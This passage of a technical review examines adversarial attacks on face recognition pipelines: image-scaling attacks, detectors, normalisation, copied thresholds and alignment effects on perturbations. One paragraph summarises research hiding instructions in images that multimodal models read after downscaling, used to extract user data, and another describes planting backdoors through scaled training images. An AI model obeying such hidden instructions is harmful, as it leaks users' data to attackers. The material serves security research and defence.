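| Lanczos | 8 (OpenCV only) | 77% | 6β | All |
| Area | β | All | β | All |

Pillow's wide kernels overlap, so each source pixel affects several output pixels. An attacker who changes a source pixel to set one output value also alters neighbouring output pixels and has to compensate.

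To test the analysis, Quiring and colleagues attacked images at scaling ratios between 2 and 10 and asked 36 people what they saw. Almost every attack produced the intended small image, regardless of the library. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed most of the attacks once the ratio exceeded 5, but with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, they always noticed the hidden picture.

The relevant scaling ratio for a face recogniser is between the face region and the crop, not between the whole photograph and the crop. A face region 200 pixels wide gives a ratio below 2, which makes an attack difficult. In a close-up from a modern camera, the ratio can easily exceed 5.

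The simplest defence is to use area interpolation. Quiring and colleagues designed two attacks against it, one that spreads the change over each block and one that alters as few pixels as possible. Both always produced the intended small image, but they largely overwrote the source, with average PSNRs of 8.6 and 6.7 decibels respectively. The second attack typically changed about half of the pixels, and never fewer than 28%. When the attacker could choose the source that best resembled the target, the averages rose to 16 and 12 decibels, but the target was still visible in every image.

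That last result may not fully apply to faces. The test images came from ImageNet, which contains photographs of all kinds of things, so even the best available match for an image may be a poor one. Two portraits with the same pose and lighting are much more alike, so an attacker might need smaller changes than in these tests. Area interpolation stops an attacker from controlling the output through a few pixels, but a perturbation spread over the whole face can still pass through it.

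The second defence repairs the image before it is resized. A selective median filter finds the pixels that the resizing method will read and replaces each one with the median of its surrounding pixels, leaving out others that the method will read. An attacker has to change about half of the surrounding pixels to control the median. The filter stopped every standard attack and restored the classifier's original answer in at least 99.6% of cases. Area interpolation restores the original answer less reliably, because the altered pixels still enter the average and can leave enough noise to cause a wrong answer. Against attackers who knew about the filter, it worked until they could change roughly 40% of the pixels around each sampled one, and changing 20% already left obvious traces.

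Anti-aliasing slightly reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. Lohn tested it with a classifier that had a 299-pixel input, and accuracy fell from 86.9% to 85.0%, which Lohn attributes to blur. Lohn also hid 1,000 small pictures in 1,000 large ones. Without anti-aliasing, the classifier named the hidden picture correctly 86.6% of the time and the visible one 0.2% of the time. With anti-aliasing, it named the hidden picture correctly 0.3% of the time and the visible one 82.1% of the time. However, anti-aliased resizing can be orders of magnitude slower for large images. That may matter on a small device, though Quiring and colleagues found their own filters nearly ten times faster than one pass through a large neural network.

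The choice of interpolation method matters little to ordinary perturbations, which cover the whole face. For image-scaling attacks it decides almost everything.

### Detecting the attack

Prevention blocks an attack without revealing that anyone attempted one, so an operator who wants to catch the attacker or check a collection of training images needs an adversarial detector.

The hidden pixels lie at regular intervals, so they produce bright peaks in a Fourier transform, which splits an image into repeating patterns. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) shows that the defender can calculate where these peaks must appear. For an output of 112 pixels, they lie at multiples of 112 steps from the centre of the transformed image. An earlier method, *Decamouflage* (2020), counted peaks wherever they occurred. It scored 50% in the 2023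 paper's tests, no better than guessing, partly because harmless objects such as a car's radiator grille also produce peaks.

The other approach works on the pixels. The defender can shrink the image, enlarge it again and compare the result with the original, or clean the image with the selective median filter and see how much it has changed.

Quiring and colleagues set each detector to raise a false alarm on about 1% of clean images. When the attack replaced the whole picture, the detector that looked for the strongest peaks near the expected positions was 100% accurate, and the one that used a median filter comparison was 99.8% accurate. When the attack changed only a small patch, accuracy fell to 90% for the best peak method and 76% for the best pixel method, which examines the image piece by piece.

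Small patches matter because they can be used to plant backdoors. In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck (2020) added a black square to some training images so that the network learned to link the square with a chosen label. When they changed 5% of the training images, the backdoor worked almost every time. Hiding the square with a scaling attack did not weaken the backdoor. The square then appeared only after resizing, so a person checking the full-size images could easily miss it. The detectors available at the time also failed to find it.

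Attackers who know about the peak methods can defeat them. In the 2023 tests, adding false peaks cut the accuracy of the strongest method to 62%, while 99% of the attacks still produced the intended result. The pictures lost some brightness and contrast but stayed recognisable. Weakening the genuine peaks cut the other peak method's accuracy to 63%, but only 84% of those attacks still worked.

The pixel methods should hold up better. Enlarging an image uses every pixel, so a picture revealed by shrinking stays visible when the image is enlarged again, and the result will differ from the original. Quiring and colleagues base this conclusion on reasoning and earlier tests of the median filter, not on new attacks. They concede that an attacker might beat the piece-by-piece version by spreading a backdoor over several pieces. They recommend using both approaches together and adding prevention.

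### Library defaults and hidden text

In 2020, safety from image-scaling attacks depended largely on which library a developer used. Lohn found that TensorFlow and OpenCV resized without anti-aliasing by default, while scikit-image applied it. PyTorch's image tools used Pillow and so benefited from its wide kernels. But a developer who called Pillow 6.0 directly got nearest-neighbour interpolation by default, the least secure method.

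Defaults change between versions, so these findings may not apply to a current installation. A test that Lohn used to illustrate anti-aliasing can check this. It involves shrinking a black image that contains a single white pixel, then repeating with the pixel in other positions. If the output is completely black for most positions, the function is skipping pixels.

Image-scaling attacks are still a problem, including for multimodal models, which process both text and pictures and often receive reduced copies of large images. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, describes hiding instructions in images so that they become readable only after this reduction. The company used them to extract users' data from several production systems.

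*Chameleon* (2025) refines the hidden instructions using the model's responses. It succeeded in 84.5% of attempts against one commercial model, compared with 32.1% for fixed attacks.

The later study *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found a narrower threat. It used images containing text that models could not recover at 512 by 512 pixels but could read after a strong reduction. The attack succeeded 58.75% of the time on average across four commercial models. The rate fell to 17.7% when the reduced image was 128 pixels wide and to 6.9% at 224. Models did not always obey the instructions they read, and web-browsing agents acted on the hidden text in only about 4% of cases.

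These success rates, which measure whether a model can read hidden text, do not apply to face recognition, where the embedding of a hidden face has to be similar enough to the target's to pass the match threshold.

### When alignment bypasses the resize function

A face recognition system may lack anti-aliasing even if its resize function has it, because alignment often warps the photograph straight into the crop without calling that function. For each of the 12,544 crop pixels, the software inverts the similarity transform to find the matching position in the photograph, then interpolates there.

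If the aligned crop covers 560 by 560 pixels of the photograph, these positions lie 5 pixels apart. A warp with a fixed bilinear kernel would read 4 of every 25 pixels, or 16%, and a nearest-neighbour warp would read 4%. Turning on anti-aliasing in the resize function would have no effect, because the program never calls that function. Quiring and colleagues point out that their analysis applies to any algorithm that gives high weight to only a small share of the pixels, which would include such a warp.

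Alignment also makes the attack harder because it tilts the grid and shifts it by fractions of a pixel, and the grid's exact position depends on the landmarks. In Lohn's attack, the hidden picture was visible only in the corners when the output was one pixel larger or smaller than planned. A small shift in a landmark could have a similar effect, and the attacker's own changes to the photograph might cause one. A white-box attacker can run the same landmark finder and correct for this, but a black-box attacker has to guess. The published experiments used plain resizing, so the attack's success rate with a landmark-based warp is unknown.

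The operator can remove this weakness by shrinking the photograph with area interpolation before warping it. In the example, reducing the photograph to a quarter of its width leaves a face region of 140 pixels. The warp then shrinks the face by a factor of only 1.25, so a bilinear kernel skips no pixels. The crops will be slightly softer, and a recogniser trained on sharper ones may lose some accuracy, so the operator should compare error rates on ordinary photographs before and after the change.

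## Pixel normalisation and the matching threshold

Once the crop has its final size, the front end rescales the pixel values. Engineers call this step normalisation, but they also use the word for several other operations, including one that happens after the recogniser produces its embedding.

### Four operations with one name

- Fixed rescaling applies one formula to every picture, such as *z* = (*x* − 127.5) / 127.5, where *x* is a pixel value.
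- Per-image standardisation uses *z* = (*x* − μ) / σ, where μ is the average pixel value of that particular crop and σ its standard deviation.
- Histogram equalisation, a lighting correction, replaces each brightness value *v* with 255 · *C*(*v*), where *C*(*v*) is the share of the crop's pixels that have the value *v* or a lower one.
- Unit-length scaling divides an embedding *e* by its own length, giving *e* / ‖*e*‖.

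Software sometimes groups different kinds of pixel normalisation under one setting. In mafqoud's *preprocessing.py*, a copy of code from the face recognition library DeepFace, the "normalization" setting offers fixed rescaling, per-image standardisation and subtraction of a training set's average values.

Scaling an embedding to unit length turns (2, 1, 2) into (0.67, 0.33, 0.67). The cosine similarity stays the same, so an attack that changes the embedding's direction works as well as before. If a system compares embeddings by their dot product, scaling prevents an attacker from raising the score by making the embedding longer. Scaling also discards the original length, which *AdaFace* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2022) uses as an estimate of image quality during training.

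### What each recogniser expects

A recogniser works best when pixel values are scaled as they were in training. The last column below shows the size of a change of 8 brightness levels under each scaling convention.

| Recogniser | Rescaling | Colour order | 8 levels become |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace models in InsightFace | (*x* − 127.5) / 127.5 | RGB | 0.0627 |
| FaceNet, 2018 model | (*x* − 127.5) / 128 | RGB | 0.0625 |
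| AdaFace, first release | (*x*/255 − 0.5) / 0.5 | BGR | 0.0627 |
| AdaFace, CVLFace release | (*x*/255 − 0.5) / 0.5 | RGB | 0.0627 |
| ImageNet object classifiers | (*x*/255 − *m*) / *s* | RGB | 0.137 to 0.140 |

The two AdaFace formulas give the same result as the ArcFace one. The FaceNet values come from OpenVINO's *facenet-20180408-102900* (2018). In the last row, *m* and *s* differ for each colour; for red, Albumentations' *Input Normalization* (2025) gives 0.485 and 0.229.

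Colour order causes trouble because OpenCV, a common image library, loads pixels as blue, green and red (BGR) by default, while frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow use red, green and blue (RGB). *Frustrated with Replicating Claims of a Shared Model?* (2018) attributes OpenCV's default to legacy reasons. The order can also differ between versions of the same recogniser. The first AdaFace release takes BGR, but the later CVLFace release takes RGB. OpenVINO's *face-recognition-resnet100-arcface-onnx* describes an ArcFace model that takes RGB in its original file and BGR after conversion to OpenVINO's format.

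Swapping the red and blue channels makes skin look bluish. *What's color got to do with it?* (2023) found that leading face recognisers are no more accurate with colour than with greyscale, so they may depend little on colour. A swap could still reduce accuracy, because a recogniser trained on natural colours has not seen bluish faces.

### Why fixed rescaling cannot remove a perturbation

Suppose an attacker changes a pixel value from *x* to *x* + δ. The recogniser then receives

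(*x* + δ − 127.5) / 127.5 = (*x* − 127.5) / 127.5 + δ / 127.5

Normalising a perturbed image gives the normalised original plus the perturbation in smaller units. A change of 8 pixel levels becomes 8/127.5, or about 0.063. The full range shrinks in the same proportion, from 255 to 2, so the change still covers 3.1% of it.

The formula is also invertible, because multiplying by 127.5 and adding 127.5 recovers the original value. An attacker who finds a successful perturbation in one set of units can therefore convert it to the other. FGSM takes the same step in both, since dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign of the gradient.

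Developers can build the rescaling into the recogniser. A 2021 discussion of InsightFace models, reposted by Lightrun, shows an ArcFace file whose network subtracts 127.5 and multiplies by 0.0078125 (1/128). Moving these two operations into the network changes neither the calculation from photograph to embedding nor its vulnerability to attack.

The units matter when comparing attack studies. A budget of 0.03 allows a change of almost 8 pixel levels on a scale from 0 to 1, but fewer than 4 on a scale from -1 to 1.

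The argument holds only if the software keeps the decimals. *Frustrated with Replicating Claims of a Shared Model?* shows that normalising pixels before converting them from whole numbers to decimals gives a different image from normalising them afterwards. If the software did the entire calculation in whole numbers, every pixel would end up as -1, 0 or 1, which would erase much of the perturbation and most of the face. Some defences also discard information, but less of it. Kilany and Mahfouz list bit-depth reduction, which merges neighbouring brightness levels and so, unlike rescaling, cannot be reversed.

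### Standardisation and lighting correction

Per-image standardisation cannot be fully inverted, because the result no longer contains μ and σ. Two crops that differ only in overall brightness and contrast come out identical. If an attacker brightens every pixel by 8 levels, standardisation removes the change. But it fixes only the mean and standard deviation of a crop that holds 37,632 numbers, so the attacker can still change almost everything else about the crop.

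Suppose a crop has a standard deviation of 50, and a perturbation raises half the values by 8 and lowers the other half by 8, in a pattern unrelated to the picture. The mean stays the same, and the standard deviation rises to √(50² + 8²), or 50.6. After normalisation, the size of the perturbation is 8/50.6 = 0.158, instead of 8/50 = 0.160. A white-box attacker can also include the calculation of the mean and standard deviation in the gradient.

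Histogram equalisation alters the picture more. It spreads out brightness levels that contain many pixels and squeezes together those that contain few. If the pixels of a dim crop are spread evenly over 50 levels, each level holds 2% of them, and equalisation places neighbouring levels 5.1 apart. A change of 8 levels then grows to about 41. Rarely used levels can merge, which erases both the perturbation and any detail there, but this affects few pixels.

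The effect on a whole crop follows from the formula. Moving one pixel down a level from *v* changes its equalised value by 255 · *p*(*v*), where *p*(*v*) is the share of pixels at that level. Averaged over all pixels, the change is

255 · Σ *p*(*v*)²

The shares of pixels at the 256 grey levels add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is at least 1/256. Equalisation therefore turns a one-level change into an average change of at least 255/256, or almost one level. As long as a perturbation is too small to alter the shares much, equalisation on average leaves it about the same size or enlarges it. Equalisation also enlarges the differences between facial features, so this doesn't show that attacks become stronger, but it gives no reason to expect them to become weaker.

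*Adversarial Examples Detection with Enhanced Image Difference Features* (2023) deliberately amplifies the traces of an attack by equalising small regions of general images, so that a detector can find them more easily.

Experiments with these operations on faces have mostly measured accuracy, and there seem to be no tests of equalisation as a defence for face recognition. *Understanding Unconventional Preprocessors in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Face Identification* (2019) cites earlier work on a network that classified facial expressions rather than identities, in which equalisation improved accuracy by 20.37% and adding noise to the images improved it by 31.33%. *Training using the VGGFace2 dataset*, part of the documentation for a popular FaceNet implementation, reports slightly better performance after fixed rescaling replaced per-image standardisation.

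### What a mismatch costs

The same documentation shows the effect of normalising images differently in training and use. The developers took a FaceNet model trained with fixed rescaling and tested it on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of test pairs. Accuracy was 99.65% with the correct rescaling and 98.87% with per-image standardisation. The effect was larger at a false-accept rate of 1 in 1,000, where the system rejected 7.6% of genuine pairs, up from 1.6%.

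Normalising pixels with the wrong formula has the same effect as editing the photograph. If a recogniser expects values from -1 to 1 and the software only divides by 255, the effect is the same as changing each pixel value *x* to 127.5 + *x*/2 and then using the correct formula. Black becomes mid-grey, white stays white and the contrast halves. The model card *ArcFace glintr100* uses this division, although it gives (*x* − 127.5)/128 as the standard ArcFace formula, and warns that mixing the two degrades similarity scores. Rescaling twice is worse, because if the software rescales a crop for an ArcFace model file that already includes this step, all the values end up between -1.004 and -0.988 and the face becomes an almost uniform black square.

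Such errors also distort attack research. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı and colleagues scored attacks twice, once with each recogniser's published preprocessing and once with the preprocessing in code released with earlier attacks. Results for individual recognisers differed by up to 25 percentage points. These differences largely cancelled out when averaged over four recognisers, so a plausible average can hide large errors for individual recognisers.

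An attacker is also at a disadvantage if the substitute model used to build the perturbation receives wrongly normalised images. In the main experiments of Parlayıcı and colleagues, a FaceNet substitute received images normalised for ImageNet, with more than twice the contrast it was designed for. With the correct normalisation, MI-FGSM lost 36% of its dodging success on aligned faces instead of 56%.

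### Thresholds copied from one study to the next

A matching threshold is calibrated on similarity scores, which depend on how the images were preprocessed. Users can easily overlook this when the software supplies the threshold. In a discussion of DeepFace reposted by Lightrun, a user noted that the library's built-in thresholds appeared to come from tests with pixel values divided by 255, and might not suit other normalisation methods.

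Parlayıcı and colleagues found a similar problem throughout the research on altering portraits to prevent recognition. Of thirteen methods published between 2021 and 2026, ten use the same four thresholds. The earliest copy they could date is in the July 2021 code of Adv-Makeup, an attack that adds eye shadow, and seven later programs repeat the values to six decimal places. None of the papers explains where the values came from.

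The thresholds are supposed to accept 1% of pairs of different people. To check this, the researchers compared all 124,750 possible pairs of 500 unaltered portraits from FFHQ, a collection of face photographs. They did this once with aligned crops and once with whole photographs shrunk to the recogniser's input size, as many of the studies do.

| Recogniser | Copied threshold | Correct for aligned crops | Correct for whole images | False accepts, aligned crops | False accepts, whole images |
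|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.202 | 1.41% | 2.32% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 1.82% | 3.67% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.467 | 0.483 | 2.04% | 2.38% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.79% | 5.36% |

The copied thresholds accepted 0.79% to 2.04% of strangers on aligned crops, but 2.32% to 5.36% on whole images. Whole images share framing and background, which makes the embeddings of different people more alike, so the threshold has to be higher.

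FFHQ doesn't identify the people in its pictures, so some pairs could show the same person. The researchers therefore repeated the test with 500 different people from CelebA-HQ. The false-accept rates were 0.5% to 2.0% on aligned crops and 1.5% to 8.9% on whole images. The difference was clear for every recogniser except FaceNet.

Pixel normalisation accounts for little of this error. Switching to each recogniser's published preprocessing changed the correct thresholds by at most 0.013, whereas switching from aligned crops to whole images changed MobileFace's threshold by 0.114.

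### Opposite errors for dodging and impersonation

The copied thresholds are too loose for whole images, so they make dodging look less successful than it is and impersonation more successful. Suppose MobileFace gives an altered whole image a similarity of 0.35. Under the copied threshold of 0.302 this is a match, which counts as a failed dodge or a successful impersonation. Under the correct threshold of 0.402 it is not a match, so both results are reversed.

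Parlayıcı and colleagues measured the effect on two impersonation methods. AMT-GAN transfers make-up from another picture onto the face, and DiffAM does the same with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. On whole images, correcting the thresholds cut AMT-GAN's success rate from 30.2% to 14.1% and DiffAM's from 31.6% to 14.7%, although the altered images were the same.

These figures come from the researchers' own runs of the two methods, so they don't show that every published result should be halved. DiffAM's original paper reports 75.79%, compared with 31.6% in the new run. DiffAM's own scoring code gave results within about one point of the researchers' measurements for each target, so the gap arose when the images were generated rather than when they were scored. Using all five of DiffAM's reference make-up styles instead of one closed only 15% of the gap.

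Published attack success rates can differ even when the thresholds are identical. Two papers tested AMT-GAN on CelebA-HQ with the same four thresholds, but one reports 77.0% success against IRSE50 and the other reports 53.3%. Neither paper documents the choice that caused the difference.

Replacing the old thresholds with newly calibrated ones does not solve the problem if the calibration uses a different front end. The researchers calibrated thresholds for three newer recognisers on aligned 112-pixel crops, again for a false-accept rate of 1%, and applied them to images prepared in other ways. With other versions of landmark alignment, the false-accept rate stayed between 0.97% and 1.11%. With whole images it rose to between 1.34% and 2.68%, and with bounding-box crops to between 2.56% and 8.86%. An operator who changes how the system crops faces therefore has to recalibrate the threshold,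 even if the recogniser stays the same.

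## How a change of crop or sampling affects a perturbation

An attacker fits a perturbation to a particular preprocessing pipeline. If the real system crops the face differently or samples different pixels, the perturbation may stop working, even though nobody meant those steps as a defence. Two studies have measured how much protection this gives. They focus on people who alter their own portraits to avoid recognition, so most of their tests concern dodging.

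### A different face detector

Croft and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the recogniser but not the front end. They ran the LowKey, MI-FGSM and TIP-IM attacks on their 3,000 photographs. TIP-IM pushes a face's embedding towards another person's. Each attack used one of seven face detectors to generate its images, and the system then cropped the faces with the same detector or a different one. The crops were plain bounding boxes. The study did not include an alignment step, but CelebA-HQ portraits are already aligned.

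Almost every altered photograph escaped recognition when the detectors matched, but the success rate fell by up to 78 percentage points when they differed. The table shows part of the results for LowKey. Each cell gives the average similarity between a photograph and its altered copy, followed by the success rate.

| Detector used by the attack | System uses the same one | System uses RetinaFace | System uses OpenCV | System uses Dlib |
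|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | -0.58, 100% | -0.01, 99% | 0.39, 66% | 0.56, 96% |
| Dlib | -0.62, 100% | 0.74, 48% | 0.68, 23% | -0.62, 100% |
| CenterFace | -0.61, 100% | 0.70, 53% | 0.71, 22% | 0.72, 80% |

MTCNN, RetinaFace and YOLOv8 draw similar boxes, so an attack made with one of them usually works against the others. CenterFace and Dlib crop the face quite differently. But box overlap explains only a little of the loss in attack success. For attacks made with CenterFace, it accounted for 15% of the variation.

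The fall of 78 points is partly due to the thresholds, which Croft and colleagues set separately for each front end. LowKey images made with MTCNN stay closer to the originals under Dlib (0.56) than under OpenCV (0.39), yet more of them succeed under Dlib, so the threshold for OpenCV must be much lower. All the worst results come from OpenCV.

The strength of the perturbations is also unclear. The paper lists limits of 8 brightness levels for LowKey and MI-FGSM and 12 for TIP-IM, but reports an average PSNR of about 12.5 decibels, which is too low for those limits because a change of at most 12 levels cannot push the PSNR below 26. Croft and colleagues expect attacks held to a noise budget to lose more of their success.

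The interpolation method mattered far less than the detector. LowKey's average similarity stayed between -0.45 and -0.59 for every combination of nearest-neighbour, bilinear, bicubic and area interpolation, and the success rate did not change. The one exception, which the paper does not discuss, was MI-FGSM with nearest-neighbour interpolation. Those images kept a similarity of 0.87 to the originals even when the system also used nearest-neighbour interpolation, and 0.99 when it used any other method.

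In these tests, the system reused the bounding box from the unaltered photograph. A real system has to find the face in the altered photograph, and the perturbation can move the box. When Croft and colleagues reran MTCNN on the altered photographs, the new boxes overlapped the old ones by 93% to 94%. If a box keeps its size and moves sideways, a 94% overlap means a shift of about 3% of its width, or 3.5 pixels in a 112-pixel crop.

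That was enough to weaken the attack even though the attacker knew both the recogniser and the detector. LowKey's average similarity rose from -0.58 to -0.30 and MI-FGSM's from -0.16 to 0. TIP-IM's hardly changed, perhaps because it randomly rotates and distorts the image during optimisation. But a recogniser also gives two strangers a similarity of 0, so the shift would seldom make a successful dodge fail.

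### The same photographs as whole images and as aligned crops

Parlayıcı and colleagues studied an attacker who does not have the system's recogniser and optimises the perturbation over the whole photograph, as much of the privacy research does. They used 1,000 FFHQ portraits of 256 by 256 pixels and four recognisers, building each perturbation on three of them and testing it on the fourth. They scored each file twice, once after shrinking the whole photograph to the recogniser's input size and once after detecting, aligning and cropping the face. Each test had its own threshold, set for a false-accept rate of 1%.

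MI-FGSM, with a budget of 16/255 everywhere, dodged recognition in 54.8% of cases on whole images but only 24.4% on aligned crops. An attack from the researchers' earlier work allows larger changes on the face than in the background, and its success rate fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%. Using RetinaFace instead of MTCNN to find the landmarks gave almost the same results.

The size of the fall depends on the budget. In a separate run with 300 photographs, MI-FGSM's success rate fell by 2.7 points at a budget of 8/255, 22.2 at 16/255 and 5.2 at 32/255. At the smallest budget, the attack succeeded so rarely that its success rate could not fall much further. At the largest, most photographs were far enough below the threshold to stay there. The similarity between each altered photograph and its original rose more evenly, by between 0.028 and 0.037 at every budget tested.

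These tests compare an altered photograph with its own original, but a real system usually holds other pictures of the person. A repeat of the experiment with 142 people from CelebA-HQ therefore compared each altered photograph with up to nine others of the same person, and counted the attack as successful only if none matched. Alignment still weakened MI-FGSM, whose success rate fell from 92.1% on whole images to 64.6% on aligned crops.

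### Where the loss comes from

To find the cause, Parlayıcı and colleagues changed the whole-image test into the aligned test one step at a time, recalibrating the threshold each time. The table gives the change in success rate in percentage points, averaged over the four recognisers. The middle column shows a version of the face-concentrated attack that spreads its budget evenly. The totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.

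| Step | MI-FGSM | Evenly spread version | Face-concentrated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping to the face | -4.7 | -3.6 | -0.4 |
| Resampling | -26.6 | -17.8 | -9.5 |
| Rotation | -1.5 | -0.3 | -0.4 |
| Landmark shift | +1.8 | +4.4 | +3.8 |
| Total | -30.9 | -17.3 | -6.6 |

A different order of steps could give somewhat different figures, but resampling clearly accounts for most of the loss. Cropping discards 39% of the photograph, including more than a third of MI-FGSM's perturbation, yet the attack loses less than 5 points, so the changes in the background evidently contributed little.

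Resampling matters because the two tests sample the face at different positions. Shrinking a whole photograph from 256 to 112 pixels samples it every 2.29 pixels. The aligned crop covers only about 199 of those 256 pixels, so the sampling points are 1.78 pixels apart and the face comes out 1.28 times larger. Alignment therefore changes both the position of the sampling grid and the scale of the face, and the researchers tested these effects separately.

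### Grid position and scale

In the first of these tests, the resampling grid shifted by half an output pixel (1.14 pixels of the photograph), while the scale and crop stayed the same. In another, the grid rotated by one degree. The table shows MI-FGSM's success rate on 200 photographs.

| Recogniser | Original grid | Half-pixel shift | One-degree rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 66.0% | 10.5% | 34.5% |
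| IRSE50 | 47.5% | 3.0% | 14.0% |
| MobileFace | 57.5% | 5.5% | 21.5% |
| FaceNet | 47.5% | 36.5% | 39.5% |

The half-pixel shift removed most of the attack's success against three recognisers, even though a person could not see the difference between the two small images. The face-concentrated attack lost at most 3.5 points in either test.

For example, suppose an attack changes three neighbouring pixels by +16, -16 and +16. With bilinear interpolation, a grid position a tenth of the way from the first pixel to the second receives a change of 0.9 × 16 - 0.1 × 16 = 12.8. After the half-pixel shift, the position lies 0.24 of the way from the second pixel to the third and receives -0.76 × 16 + 0.24 × 16 ≈ -8.3, so the change reverses sign. If the attack had raised all three pixels by 16, the position would have received +16 both before and after the shift.

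FaceNet is the exception in the table because it takes 160-pixel images, while the other three recognisers take 112-pixel ones. A perturbation built on those three was not fitted to FaceNet's grid, so it lost less there. When FaceNet used the 112-pixel grid, MI-FGSM's loss on aligned crops grew from 9.5 to 28.5 points. Some of the apparent transfer between recognisers in published tests therefore comes from a shared resampling grid.

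Enlarging the face affects the attacks differently. The researchers enlarged it gradually, using landmarks from the unaltered photographs so that the perturbation could not disturb the alignment. Against IR152, the face-concentrated attack succeeded on 96.7% of whole images and 95.3% of aligned crops at the same scale. The rate fell to 71.0% when the face was enlarged 1.28 times and to 52.3% at 1.47 times. MI-FGSM had already lost most of its success at the original scale because alignment had moved the grid, and enlarging the face made little further difference.

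Portraits in LADN, a third image collection, are framed much like an aligned crop, so alignment enlarges the face by a factor of only 1.10. On those portraits, alignment raised the similarity between altered and original faces by 0.011 for the face-concentrated attack, compared with 0.063 on FFHQ. For MI-FGSM, the rise was 0.112, compared with 0.134 on FFHQ. This is as expected if scale weakens the face-concentrated attack and grid position weakens MI-FGSM. The figures exclude MobileFace, for which similarity usually changed in the opposite direction, for reasons the researchers can only partly explain.

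The fineness of the pattern largely determines whether an attack depends on the grid. When the researchers designed MI-FGSM's perturbation at 128 by 128 pixels and then enlarged it, which rules out the finest detail, the half-pixel shift reduced its success rate by 4.5 points instead of 30.0. The smoother perturbation also did better on aligned crops, with 55.0% success compared with 40.7% for the finer one.

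Concentrating the budget on the face also reduced the loss on aligned crops, from 21.7 to 6.9 points, with the same average budget and no restriction on fine detail. However, the largest changes on the face were twice as big as in the evenly spread version, so the comparison also reflects a stronger attack there.

### Why the two studies disagree about misplaced landmarks

Croft and colleagues found that an attack became weaker when the perturbation moved the detected face region. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that moving the landmarks made an attack stronger, by 1.8 to 4.4 points. The results differ because of the image on which each study built its perturbation.

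Croft and colleagues optimised their perturbations on the detected crop. If the crop moves, the perturbation no longer lines up with the pixels it was fitted to, and the attack weakens. Parlayıcı and colleagues optimised theirs on the whole photograph, so the perturbations already no longer matched the pixels by the time the face was aligned. The perturbation moved the landmarks by an average of 2.56 pixels, which left the altered face slightly out of position relative to the original. This misalignment lowered the similarity a little more, which helps someone who wants to avoid a match.

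If this explanation is right, the benefit should be smaller for perturbations optimised on aligned faces, and it was. For MI-FGSM on FFHQ, moving the landmarks lowered the similarity by 0.009 when the attack was optimised on whole images, but by only 0.002 when the optimisation included alignment.

### Perturbations made for aligned crops

If a perturbation works best on the grid it was built for, one built on aligned crops should do better on aligned crops than on whole images. TIP-IM, the method in *Towards Face Encryption by Generating Adversarial Identity Masks* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2020), can be used to test this because it detects and aligns the face before computing the perturbation. At each step, it moves the embedding away from the original and towards one of several other people, choosing the target that offers the most progress.

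Parlayıcı and colleagues computed TIP-IM's perturbation on the aligned crop, warped it back into the full photograph, and tested the resulting files both as whole images and as aligned crops. As they had predicted, the success rate was higher on aligned crops (42.9%) than on whole images (17.8%), and it rose for all four recognisers. In the usual whole-image test, TIP-IM had looked like the weakest of four attacks by a wide margin, but on aligned crops its result was within the range of the others. The settings differed from those of the original paper, so the direction of the change is more informative than the success rates.

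An attacker can include alignment when optimising over the full photograph. Once the landmarks are known, each pixel in the aligned crop is a weighted sum of source pixels, so the gradient can pass from the recogniser through the crop to the photograph. Parlayıcı and colleagues shifted the landmarks by small random amounts at each step to allow for detection errors. They also alternated at random between the aligned crop and the whole image so that the perturbation would work on both.

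| Attack | Whole images | Aligned crops |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| MI-FGSM, optimised with alignment | 68.2% | 74.6% |
| Face-concentrated attack | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| Face-concentrated attack, optimised with alignment | 95.9% | 98.2% |

For both attacks, this more than made up for the loss. MI-FGSM perturbations optimised with MTCNN landmarks still succeeded on 73.0% of aligned crops when the system used RetinaFace. Since five-point alignment removes most of the variation between detectors, the attacker doesn't need to know which detector the system uses.

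Some of the gain comes from varying the image during optimisation rather than from knowing how it will be aligned. Randomly rescaling the image recovered about half of the 12.2 points that the face-concentrated attack gained on aligned crops. Croft and colleagues similarly averaged over nine randomly chosen crops and resizing methods at each step. This raised the success rate of LowKey images made with MTCNN as the starting detector from 66% to 90% against a system using OpenCV. But the random crops came from the same library of detectors as the tests, so this does not show how well the method would work against an unfamiliar detector.

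The idea of including the front end is not new. Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, wrote it into the formula that their attack maximises. For one recogniser *f*, LowKey looks for the altered photograph *x*′ that maximises

(‖*f*(*A*(*x*)) − *f*(*A*(*x*′))‖² + ‖*f*(*A*(*x*)) − *f*(*A*(*G*(*x*′)))‖²) / (2‖*f*(*A*(*x*))‖) − α · LPIPS(*x*, *x*′)

*A* stands for detection, alignment and resizing to 112 pixels, and *G* for a slight blur. The two squared distances measure how far the embedding has moved from the original, without and with the blur. LPIPS estimates how different the two photographs look to a person, and α weights this estimate. LowKey averages the score over four recognisers to improve transfer. The blur encourages smoother changes, which should also make the perturbation less sensitive to the position of the grid.

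### Newer recognisers and commercial services

The four recognisers in the main tests date from 2016 to 2019, so Parlayıcı and colleagues also scored the same files with three newer InsightFace models that no attack had used during optimisation. The table gives each attack's success rate on whole images, on aligned crops, and on aligned crops when the attack was optimised with alignment.

| Recogniser | Attack | Whole images | Aligned crops | Aligned crops, optimised with alignment |
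|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | MI-FGSM | 31.1% | 0.6% | 38.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Face-concentrated | 69.0% | 25.8% | 81.6% |
| MobileFaceNet | MI-FGSM | 58.9% | 5.9% | 62.2% |
| MobileFaceNet | Face-concentrated | 91.3% | 73.1% | 97.5% |
| ResNet-100 | MI-FGSM | 32.6% | 0.7% | 42.0% |
| ResNet-100 | Face-concentrated | 66.2% | 20.5% | 78.4% |

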